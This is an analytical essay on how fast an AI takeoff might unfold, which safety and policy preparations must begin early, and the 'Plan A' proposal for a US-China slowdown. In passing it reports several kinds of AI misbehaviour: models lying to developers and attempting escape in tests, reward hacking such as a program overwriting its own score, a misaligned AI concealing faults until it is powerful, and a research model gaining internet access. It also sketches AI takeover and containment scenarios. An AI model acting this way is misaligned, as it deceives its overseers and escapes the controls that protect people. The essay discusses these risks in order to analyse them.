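Public attention to cyberattacks depends heavily on how much they disrupt daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which drew little attention abroad. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States and led the White House to get involved, although the hackers never reached the pipeline's controls. If attacks become steadily more frequent, people may also get used to them.

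Even a clear incident can be easy to explain away. The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, observed that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", so people can disagree about whether the same incident is a warning or a minor bug. AI models have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the response as a collective shrug, because the incidents were rare and the tests contrived. It predicts that by the time a model tries harder, people will be used to such stories.

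People may also draw the wrong lesson from an accident, because an AI they can stop is probably much weaker than the one they most need to worry about. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the danger was misuse and that the world needed better AI for defence. A weak AI might also behave well only because it could not get away with behaving badly, and its good behaviour would then reveal little about what a stronger one would do.

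Learning from a failure also requires finding its cause. NASA's engineers understood the Apollo 1 spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes of the fire that killed its crew in 1967 and redesign it. According to the supplement, when an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out why it happened. Trial and error can then make the visible failures less common without fixing the underlying problem.

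Societies also don't always act on the disasters they notice. Many experts thought that Covid might have escaped from a laboratory, but research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing with few restrictions in most of the world in August 2025.

There are reasons to be more hopeful. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that early writers were too quick to assume there would be no useful warnings. AI is very good at some things and poor at others, so a system that tried to take control might overestimate itself and fail in public. People may also take the risk seriously without a disaster. *Warning shots*, another 2026 post, notes that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and reports that concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation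 post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views in September. Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. An argument can therefore win attention without an accident, though winning attention is still far from passing a law.

### When gradualness makes the difference

A gradual takeoff helps with failures that appear early, do limited damage and have a cause that engineers can find, such as a leaky filter or a model that gives dangerous medical advice. It helps much less if an AI behaves well only while it is weak, or if a change benefits most people until it is too late to reverse.

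Whether a gradual takeoff is safer also depends on who learns of a problem and what they can do about it. A company may see a warning months before the public does, and competition gives it a reason to carry on. Someone outside the company therefore needs to see the evidence and have the authority to stop a release. If rivals are close behind, they have to stop too, or the company that pauses loses its lead.

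If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the evidence of a problem becomes clearer as people's power to respond declines. In year 6 of the fifteen-year example, most firms might still need their workers, and a general strike could still force a government to negotiate. By year 14 the danger might be obvious to everyone, but a strike might achieve nothing.

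## Which preparations must come early and which can wait

If people will lose the ability to respond to a danger as it becomes clearer, they should prepare before it is clear. But they cannot prepare for everything at once, and work done too early can be wasted. Bostrom expected most advance preparation to be wasted in this way. Whether a task should start now depends on what people would gain by waiting and whether they could still do it later.

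### What people gain by waiting

The further in the future a problem is, the harder it is to see what will solve it. The philosopher Toby Ord called this nearsightedness in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Someone might work for ten years on a method for keeping self-improving AI safe, then find that another part of the problem mattered more, that ordinary AI research would have produced the method anyway, or that regulation would have done more good. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research on a risk decades away had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

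Alexander favoured an early start, but in 2015 he described the same worry with an example from a debate with his readers. If Alan Turing had set out to stop computer hacking in 1945, he might have suggested locking punch cards in a box to keep them from German spies. Early laws can also fail to anticipate new technology, as the EU found when ChatGPT appeared after the first draft of the AI Act.

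Later work may also have more money, more people and far better tools. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon find promising drugs much faster than chemists can, more searching by hand today helps only until that AI arrives, because its discoveries will then far outnumber the earlier ones.

### What people lose by waiting

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that waiting makes a technology harder to control. While a technology is new, people can still change how it develops, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow", because firms and customers depend on the technology.

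Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse, rather than relying on better forecasting alone (Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A country can keep several technologies in use, prefer many small installations to a few huge ones, and avoid projects with high fixed costs and long lead times. Preparation of this kind doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong. For example, a hospital can drop an AI system that proves harmful only if it has kept enough staff to work without it.

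Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but often manageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that industrial democracies have done well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways. For example, the chemistry of a new engine's exhaust is easy to understand, even though the engine itself may be hard to understand. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road, but they eventually cleaned them up. The article also counts nuclear power and civil aviation as successes, because a limited number of competent operators could build in several layers of safety.

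The article finds that regulators have had more trouble with newly discovered kinds of harm, with harms that depend on how people and politicians react, and with technologies whose uses are broad and poorly defined. Most risks from AI fall into these groups. A pandemic started with AI's help is a partial exception. The AI would be new, but viruses would still spread through air and contact, so people can work on many defences without knowing which model an attacker will use.

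Ord's essay also gives reasons to do some work early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it comes, and training is useful for longer at the start of a career. Recruitment compounds, and Ord thought an early hour of building a movement could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. Some work also has to be done in order, just as builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least sure how much this last reason mattered, because the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most. The encryption standards, which took nearly eight years, are a stronger example.

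In 2014 Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on training, recruitment and setting a direction, and leave most specialist research until later. He cited a survey in which experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. The decade he was planning for is over and many forecasts are now much earlier, so the same reasoning now favours specialist research.

Even in 2015, Alexander thought some specialist research was worth doing because some problems affect almost any AI of a broad type, although he was only about 50 percent confident that the research could help. For example, an AI that learns from rewards may find a way to raise its score without doing the task. Alexander recalled hearing of a program, evolved to write code, that broke into the function measuring its success and set the score to an absurdly high number. Reinforcement learning later became central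 to training language models, which sometimes cheat in similar ways, so this concern is still relevant. Another problem he listed, how an AI should respond to very unlikely threats with enormous stakes, has so far mattered less in practice.

He also doubted that later researchers could trust what they saw in weaker systems. Animal brains evolved for hundreds of millions of years without developing protection against heroin, because no animal could make the drug until humans did. Similarly, a design might work in every AI that people test and fail only in one clever enough to exploit its weakness. Waiting for more evidence would then make researchers more confident without revealing that weakness.

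### A test for what must start now

A task must begin now if it will take at least as long as the time left before people need the result. It must also begin now if the chance to do it will soon pass, even if the work is quick. Otherwise it can wait, and it should wait if doing it later would take much less money or effort, or would be better informed.

The table applies the lead-time part of this test to five tasks, using illustrative numbers and assuming the takeoff starts today. The deadline for each task, when people need the result, is set as a share of the takeoff because everything arrives sooner in a shorter one. "Late" shows how long after the deadline the work would finish even if it began today.

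| Task | Lead time (years) | Share of the takeoff before people need it | 2-year takeoff | 10-year takeoff | 20-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research: a reliable check of an AI's real goals | 8 | Three-quarters | 6.5 years late | 6 months late | Can wait 7 years |
| Verification technology for agreements on AI | 6 | Half | 5 years late | 1 year late | Can wait 4 years |
| Support for displaced workers | 3 | Half | 2 years late | Can wait 2 years | Can wait 7 years |
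| Law on AI and power | 4 | A quarter | 3.5 years late | 1.5 years late | Can wait 1 year |
| Defences against pandemics | 5 | A quarter | 4.5 years late | 2.5 years late | Start now |

Support for workers takes the least time to prepare because governments already know how to pay benefits, though retraining would take longer. Laws to limit the power people gain from AI must come early because those who gain it will resist them. Pandemic defences must also come early because one person with a capable model could do great harm before most firms have adopted AI.

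On these numbers, support for workers is the only preparation that can wait in a ten-year takeoff. In a twenty-year takeoff, people could still finish everything in time, and some preparations could wait for years. The premise that some preparations cannot wait therefore clearly holds for ten years, but only barely for twenty.

The lead times are the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody knows how long alignment research will take, and if it takes 16 years instead of eight, it will finish a year late even in a twenty-year takeoff. Some of that research has to start early to find out how hard the problem is. AI could also shorten the lead times. If it halved all of them, work that began today would be ready in time for a ten-year takeoff in all five cases, but in none for a two-year takeoff. Halving is more plausible for research than for passing a law.

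Delay also does more harm to some preparations than to others. If support for workers arrives two years late, many people will suffer, but a government can compensate them afterwards. A law against using AI to seize power may be worthless if it is late, because whoever has seized power won't pass it. Some preparations would also waste more effort than others if they started too early. Stockpiles of masks and better ventilation would help against a natural pandemic even if the takeoff took fifty years, while a detailed law about today's AI models might soon be useless.

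Finding a way to verify an agreement can take a long time, even when the eventual solution is simple. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) gives an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear-capable bombers, but each had to prove to the other that it had destroyed the planes. Someone eventually suggested cutting them in half with a huge saw, where the other side's spy planes could see the result. Ord says people think of such things only after working on a problem for quite a long time. An agreement to limit AI training would need an equally convincing method for computer chips, which are much easier to hide than bombers.

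### Leaving problems to later AI

A sceptic might accept all this and still work only on alignment, because a misaligned first superintelligence would take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one could handle the remaining problems better than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's desires, because both will probably come late, though they would still like a few people to become experts in them.

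They think the argument fails when a problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. A political leader or the head of an AI company might use AI well short of superintelligence to take control of a country. Forethought thinks this danger will probably come before that of a takeover by AI itself, because an AI with powerful human allies has an easier task. Nobody could then use a later superintelligence to reverse the coup, because the people who had seized power would control it.

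Some opportunities also disappear before superintelligence arrives. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to reach major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one had barely changed in nearly sixty years, so new rules could still be in force when companies start mining asteroids. AI researchers could also refuse, as a group, to work for any company or government that crossed certain lines, but that threat would be much weaker once AI could do their jobs.

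Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each promise that, if they build superintelligence first, the other will get 20 percent of the resulting power and resources. To a cautious government, a guaranteed 20 percent is worth more than a 20 percent chance of getting everything. But a country has less reason to sign if it already believes it is far ahead, and nothing to gain by signing once it has won. The loser also needs a way to hold the winner to its promise, so the deal depends on verification technology that may take years to develop.

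People can sometimes postpone a problem instead of solving it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing, at least temporarily, not to send probes to settle other star systems. People could then use superintelligence to help decide how to govern such settlements before anyone had claimed those systems. The agreement would still take preparation, but it would probably be easier to write than a complete system of law for other stars.

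Even where later AI can help, people have to prepare to use it. In early 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models available to the public. Changing procurement rules, securing the systems and training staff all take time. Companies also have to decide early how an AI should behave when its instructions conflict, for example if a president orders something that may violate the constitution. If they wait until a crisis, the person giving the order may decide instead.

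The same applies to AI companies' plans to use AI for alignment. In The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, Cotra describes a possibly short period in which AI can greatly speed up AI research but is not yet completely beyond human control. Companies say they will move resources into alignment and security during this period. Wiblin, the interviewer, notes that none has committed to a specific share of its AI labour and that competition could make the promise very hard to keep. A company could commit to a share now, without knowing what the research will involve. Waiting for better information makes little sense because the main obstacle will be the temptation to use the same AI to stay ahead of rivals.

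### What others will do anyway

What is worth doing now depends partly on how much work others will do later. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that this amount depends heavily on the kind of takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the few people already worried have to do most of the research. In a slow one, AI transforms much of the world before AGI arrives, and weaker systems show many of the same faults as AGI would. Companies then have their own reasons to fix those faults and can pay far more researchers than anyone could recruit beforehand. People who start early should therefore try to work out what those researchers will leave undone.

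Shlegeris gives the example of using AI models to help people evaluate another model's answers. He had thought of this as a research proposal but came to expect that companies would do simple versions of it anyway, since they would already be asking models for help with everything else. An early researcher could add more by finding where these methods stop being reliable.

Even if companies mostly fix the faults they can see, Shlegeris's advice still applies, because fixing hidden faults is the work that commercial research is likely to leave undone.

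A large workforce cannot always make up for a late start. If a research programme consists of sequential steps that take eleven years in total, a ten-year takeoff is too short, no matter how many people join in year eight. Every developer with enough computing power must also learn the resulting method and accept that it is necessary. Geologists took decades to accept plate tectonics, even without commercial pressure to release a product before competitors.

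In a soft takeoff, some of the tasks in the table will attract help without much advance effort, because voters who lose their jobs will demand support and companies will want to prevent failures that embarrass them. But verification technology has few customers until governments want an agreement, and limits on the power of AI companies have powerful opponents. Early work on these two tasks probably adds more, even though their illustrative lead times are shorter than alignment research's.

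### Planning for short and long takeoffs

Nobody knows which column of the table applies. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) addresses a closely related problem, how to plan when the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain. His 80 percent range for that date ran from three years away to a hundred. He compares planners who choose the most convenient date to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. Waiting for certainty won't work either, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events are under way.

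Long projects can still be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and in March 2026 he put the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at about one in five. On those estimates, a book keeps about 80 percent of the expected value it would have with no deadline. If the chance were one in two, it would keep half.

The same calculation works for the length of a takeoff. Suppose a takeoff has a 40 percent chance of lasting two years, a 40 percent chance of lasting ten and a 20 percent chance of lasting twenty. An eight-year project then has a 60 percent chance of finishing before the takeoff ends. To be worth choosing over a quick project that is certain to finish, the eight-year project would have to do at least 1.7 times as much good if it succeeded. If the chance of a two-year takeoff were 80 percent, the eight-year project would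 have to do at least five times as much good.

How much to discount long projects depends on the forecast. According to Wiblin, Ord still thought, in an interview recorded in July 2026, that self-improvement probably would not set off an intelligence explosion. The interview came before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and anyone who accepts the forecasts that followed that assessment should discount long projects more heavily.

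Short scenarios may also deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) assumes that each doubling of the total work on a problem adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Under that assumption, an extra year of one person's work adds ten times as much to the chance if the total will be 1,000 such years than if it will be 10,000. If AI comes soon, people have less time to work on the problem, so each contribution matters more.

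Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years later than 2015. To find the relative value of work on the early case, he multiplied three ratios:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The first number is how likely the early case was compared with the later one. The second reflects how much better people could tell what would be useful in the early case. The third is how many times more work the later problem would eventually receive. Work on the early case comes out about three times as valuable as work on the later one, even though the early case was less than a quarter as likely.

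A second model reverses the result. It assumes that work today attracts more people, who attract still more, so it compares how much work each problem has already received. The later problem had received about three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, making work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable. The inputs are medians of widely varying guesses by a handful of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest guess for every input and more than 150 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that early scenarios might deserve more attention than they were getting.

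Weights like these can greatly change a plan. *Timelines to what*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives scenarios before 2029 three times the weight of those between 2029 and 2036, and gives scenarios after 2036 a third of the weight of that middle period. If the three periods had probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 percent, the earliest would receive 53 percent of the effort and the latest 12 percent. But the post warns that these weights may be completely wrong, because they come from survey answers to a somewhat different question.

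The right weight also depends on who is acting and what they want to achieve. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It tentatively concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who want to prevent an AI takeover should concentrate on the earlier part of the next two to ten years, because they can start immediately. Funders may do more good in the later part, since new organisations need time to hire and train people before they can spend tens of billions of dollars well.

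For problems other than AI takeover, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power, the note gives most weight to scenarios more than ten years away, because improving the future only matters if people keep control of it, and they are more likely to do so if they have longer to prepare. According to the note, later arrival would probably also bring a slower takeoff. But this is not a reason to postpone the many laws and agreements limiting power that have to come early, since a long takeoff doesn't keep open an option that will close in two years.

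Giving short scenarios extra weight makes sense only if something can still be done in them. A programme to interest schoolchildren in AI safety, for example, would do little good in a two-year takeoff, however much weight a funder gave that case. None of the five tasks in the table would be ready within two years, so someone preparing only for a takeoff that short should choose different work, such as emergency plans that use existing safety methods. Some of this work would also be useful in a longer takeoff.

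### Starting after the takeoff has begun

If the takeoff began when AI started to speed up AI research noticeably, it had probably begun by late 2026. That would make it too late to prepare before the takeoff, but people can still act before particular options disappear. Researchers have to make any pledge before AI replaces them, and rivals have to agree to share power before one side is sure of winning. Both could remain possible for another ten years or for only one more year.

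People can also agree now on when to act later. Forethought suggests choosing a clear trigger in advance, such as AI automating half of the work of machine learning researchers, because people may never agree that something serious is happening if AI advances in modest steps. A legislature could pass emergency powers that take effect only when AI reaches the trigger. This would avoid some of the drawbacks of regulating too early, and legislators wouldn't have to negotiate the powers during a crisis. But AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own automation, so the law would also have to give an outside body access to it.

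When a task would take too long to finish, people may be able to do a useful part of it first. Inspectors could learn to count the chips in the largest data centres before anyone can check what those chips are computing. Governments could stockpile masks while scientists work on vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses. These measures would leave gaps, but they could be ready in time if the takeoff lasts several years.

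Some tasks have no useful partial version. For example, a half-finished method for checking an AI's real goals may only give people false confidence in that AI. If the method needs eight more years of research and the takeoff has four years left, it would be ready only as the takeoff ended, even if AI doubled the pace of research. To have it before then, people would have to make the takeoff last longer.

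## Whether a takeoff can be stretched to a decade by choice

The most detailed proposal for making the takeoff last longer is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

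### What the two countries would agree

Kokotajlo, one of the writers, set out four principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez:

- Governments buy time by banning intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research.
- Companies publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centres, while customers' conversations stay private.
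- Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so that nobody has an overwhelming lead.
- If the agreement breaks down, both sides destroy the computing power they have added since it began.

The agreement starts in 2029. Each country has to know where the other's chips are, which is made easier by the fact that few companies design AI chips and few factories make them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the project's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The traced chips would go to licensed data centres, which the other country could audit with monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop.

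In the early 2030s, companies train more capable models, up to a limit that both governments raise together. In 2035 they stop, once the models match top human experts. For the next five years, enormous numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside data centres secure enough to hold them even if they are misaligned. Development restarts in 2040, but the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by then.

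### What the slower decade would contain

Life under Plan A would still feel fast. By 2032–33, output grows by about 85 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in less than 14 months. Governments then cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting computing power and selling permits, and they also limit robots. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, expects the robot permits, at around $200,000 each, to slow growth significantly and to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

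By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 per person a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

In a footnote to the scenario, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, equivalent to about 180 years of growth at 3 percent, compared with 106 years in the fifteen-year example. Plan A therefore lengthens the capability takeoff but leaves the impact takeoff extremely fast. If output doubles every year, it grows about 23 times as fast as today. A problem that would otherwise arrive in fifty years would then arrive in a little over two, too soon for almost every adaptation discussed earlier.

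Kokotajlo expects society to change less than these numbers suggest, because people will still think at their usual speed even with AI advisers. The growth figures may also be far too high. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely before the late 2030s. If they are right, the decade would be much calmer.

### Whether ten years would be enough

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez he was "not even sure a decade would be enough" to solve alignment, and thought it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. A misaligned AI might hide its faults until it no longer had to, so researchers could not rely on tests to reveal them. They might also have to stop several times and retrain a model with a different design. Kokotajlo hopes that a billion trustworthy AIs, each as good as a human researcher and thinking 100 times as fast, could finish the work in a few years.

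Plan A lets AI improve during the slowdown because safety research done on earlier systems may not apply to later ones. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors, argues that five years of delay could reduce the danger more than ten if researchers used the time better. Ten years of safety research before the invention of the transformer might have produced little that applied to today's language models, which are based on that design.

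The same co-author gives a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50 percent if they only impose harsh limits on computing power, and 20 percent if nobody slows down. These are personal judgements. Kokotajlo is less optimistic and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent.

The writers give a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like the plan will happen. One of them also estimates a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years. Together, these estimates imply a 2.5 to 10 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and keep it intact for a decade.

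The risk of breakdown is also a reason not to plan for a much longer slowdown. Alexander points out that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that hid 1.5 percent of its computing power might reach its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on university equipment, which no inspector could track.

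### The race after a broken agreement

Companies that pause their research may keep buying chips. If they do, and the agreement to pause then fails, they resume the race with far more computing power than when they stopped.

Davidson calls these chips "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Unused software ideas would add to the danger. Companies would publish new methods that governments had banned them from using, and anyone who broke the ban could adopt them all at once.

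How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the agreement. If an uncontrolled takeoff was almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster changes little. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the slowdown could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

Plan A accepts this risk because chips are easier to guard than ideas. Extra computing power also lets companies choose safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in words people can read. To limit the danger, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would blow up its data centres rather than let its rival capture them. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running.

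Davidson doubts that governments would go through with the destruction. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here, the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres after the United States cheated, since China would lose its own as well. Even a few days of hesitation could be too long. The two countries would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise they could soon rebuild.

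### How long an agreement could hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates when growing computing power would make a pause too expensive to police. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a full-speed takeoff takes 18 months, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that two countries pause when one is six months ahead of the other.

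If the country that is behind starts cheating on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its original lag because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader, and there is less to copy as it gets closer. More computing power cuts the catch-up time to 8.6 months after a year of pause and 5.7 months after two. The visible gap between the countries is still the same after two years, but the leader has less than half as long to detect cheating and respond.

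Gan then assigns illustrative values to the possible outcomes. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and successful cheating is worth 3.2. If a cheat has a chance *p* of being caught in time, which leads to an open race, cheating is worth

3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 3.2 − 2.2*p*

This is at most 2.5 if *p* is at least 32 percent, so inspectors need roughly a one-in-three chance of finding a violation before the cheat catches up.

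Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. In the example, that pays for inspections that would take 18 months on average to discover a violation and have a 32 percent chance of discovering it within 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of pause, and from then on the agreement costs more to enforce than it is worth.

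Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. The limit also moves to 25.5 months if both countries commit to the same safety research, because that makes cooperation more valuable. These figures are not forecasts for a real treaty, since Gan chose the national values for illustration.

Plan A's five-year pause looks far too long by this standard, but its computing power grows more slowly in the late 2030s, doubling about every 18 months at the middle of the projected range. With that growth rate and everything else unchanged, Gan's equations give a limit of a little over five years. But Plan A pauses with much more capable AI, which in Gan's model does research ten times as fast on the same chips, so someone who cheated could catch up sooner. Whether the pause could last depends heavily on how cheap monitoring is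 and how slowly computing power grows.

### Slowing down alone

A country could also slow its own companies without waiting for a treaty. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three companies racing through the same 18-month takeoff with three that follow a common rule on how much computing power they use for research. The rule that serves their joint interests stretches the takeoff to 69 months and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Each company races because it would get all the benefit of arriving first but bear only part of the danger. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly in response.

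This calculation leaves out foreign rivals. When Gan adds one, a pace chosen for the domestic companies alone lets the foreign rival overtake them after about 14 months. A monthly limit on risk can increase the global risk of catastrophe, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a less careful rival catch up. In one case, the risk rises from 80 to 97 percent.

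Growing computing power can also free chips for safety research if the delay is short enough for the company to keep its lead. If computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its chips, instead of half, to follow its original research path. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that spends that year on safety research and then uses the freed chips for more of it. In the most favourable versions of the model, a delay of at most a year cuts the risk from 75 to 8 percent. This works only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how much it reduces the risk.

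### Stopping completely or limiting chips

Some critics think Plan A allows too much. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of control at 98 percent if research continues roughly as it is now. The commenter wanted a ban on new models and, until that was possible, penalties for sharing new methods. Controls on large data centres would fail if someone published an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware.

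Kokotajlo replied that a full halt is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A, but that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any such algorithm and could run it in secret. Under a full halt, researchers would also get less done before the agreement breaks down, because they would not have better AI to help them.

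Another commenter preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. Of these proposals, this is the most likely to produce a takeoff longer than a decade, if research depends on computing power for experiments. If better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, the delay would be shorter.

Davidson also leans towards limiting chips first. Governments could ban new chips and chip factories, then let software improve gradually. If software proved too hard to make safe, they could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy data centres that had become valuable. The main drawbacks are that software leaks more easily to secret projects and that efficient models may reason in ways people cannot read. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer and supports the basic idea of Plan A.

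### The case against slowing

Opponents of any slowdown argue that it could postpone cures for diseases and leave people exposed for longer to wars and pandemics that better AI might help prevent. About 60 million people die every year, so if superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths. Even Alexander, who supports Plan A, calls preventing technological progress historically one of the worst possible bets.

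That is a very large loss, but a delay that reduced the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million people on average, without counting future generations. So the comparison depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk. Plan A would also keep many of the benefits, since AI as good as the best human scientists would be working on medicine from the mid-2030s.

A slowdown could also shift power towards a rival. Plan A lets China nearly catch up in chips and makes American algorithms public. Davidson worries that if the deal then failed, China would be more likely to win the race, and that a Chinese victory could leave one dictator ruling the world. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of such a dictatorship.

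Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objects that Plan A rests on bad economics, including the assumption that AI will spread and transform society extremely fast. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* defends the plan as a way to give companies and governments more time for trial and error. If Krier is right that adoption will be slower, people will have more time to adjust even without a treaty. But slow adoption would hardly delay AI research, which the treaty is mainly meant to limit.

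A slowdown can also come too early. If governments pause AI development while AI is still too weak for safety research on it to be much use, they might use up public support and have none left for another pause when it matters more.

### What companies and governments have tried

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

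These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable research when it finds a problem and use the time to improve its safeguards. But they lasted less than four weeks in total, and no rival was obliged to stop. OpenAI's business also continued during the second pause. On 29 September the company presented a new personal assistant and other products (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The pauses did not test whether the company was willing to lose its lead, as a pause of several years would.

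On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators, but sets no penalties or limit on speed. Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start". In Gan's model, such audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but they would not slow the race because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

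British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to reach a broader agreement in 2027, when Britain leads the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November he called for countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The deal, which he calls the Manchester Compact, would cover people's ability to step in, incident reporting and outside safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

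Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The compact could help governments learn of failures sooner, but none of these measures would by itself slow development. To slow it, countries would also have to agree on limits and be able to check one another's chips.

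Timing may be the hardest part. In Plan A, the agreement begins in 2029, but by November 2026 forecasters at its publisher expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone slowed development first. If they are right, governments would need a temporary limit before the equipment to monitor a lasting one was ready.
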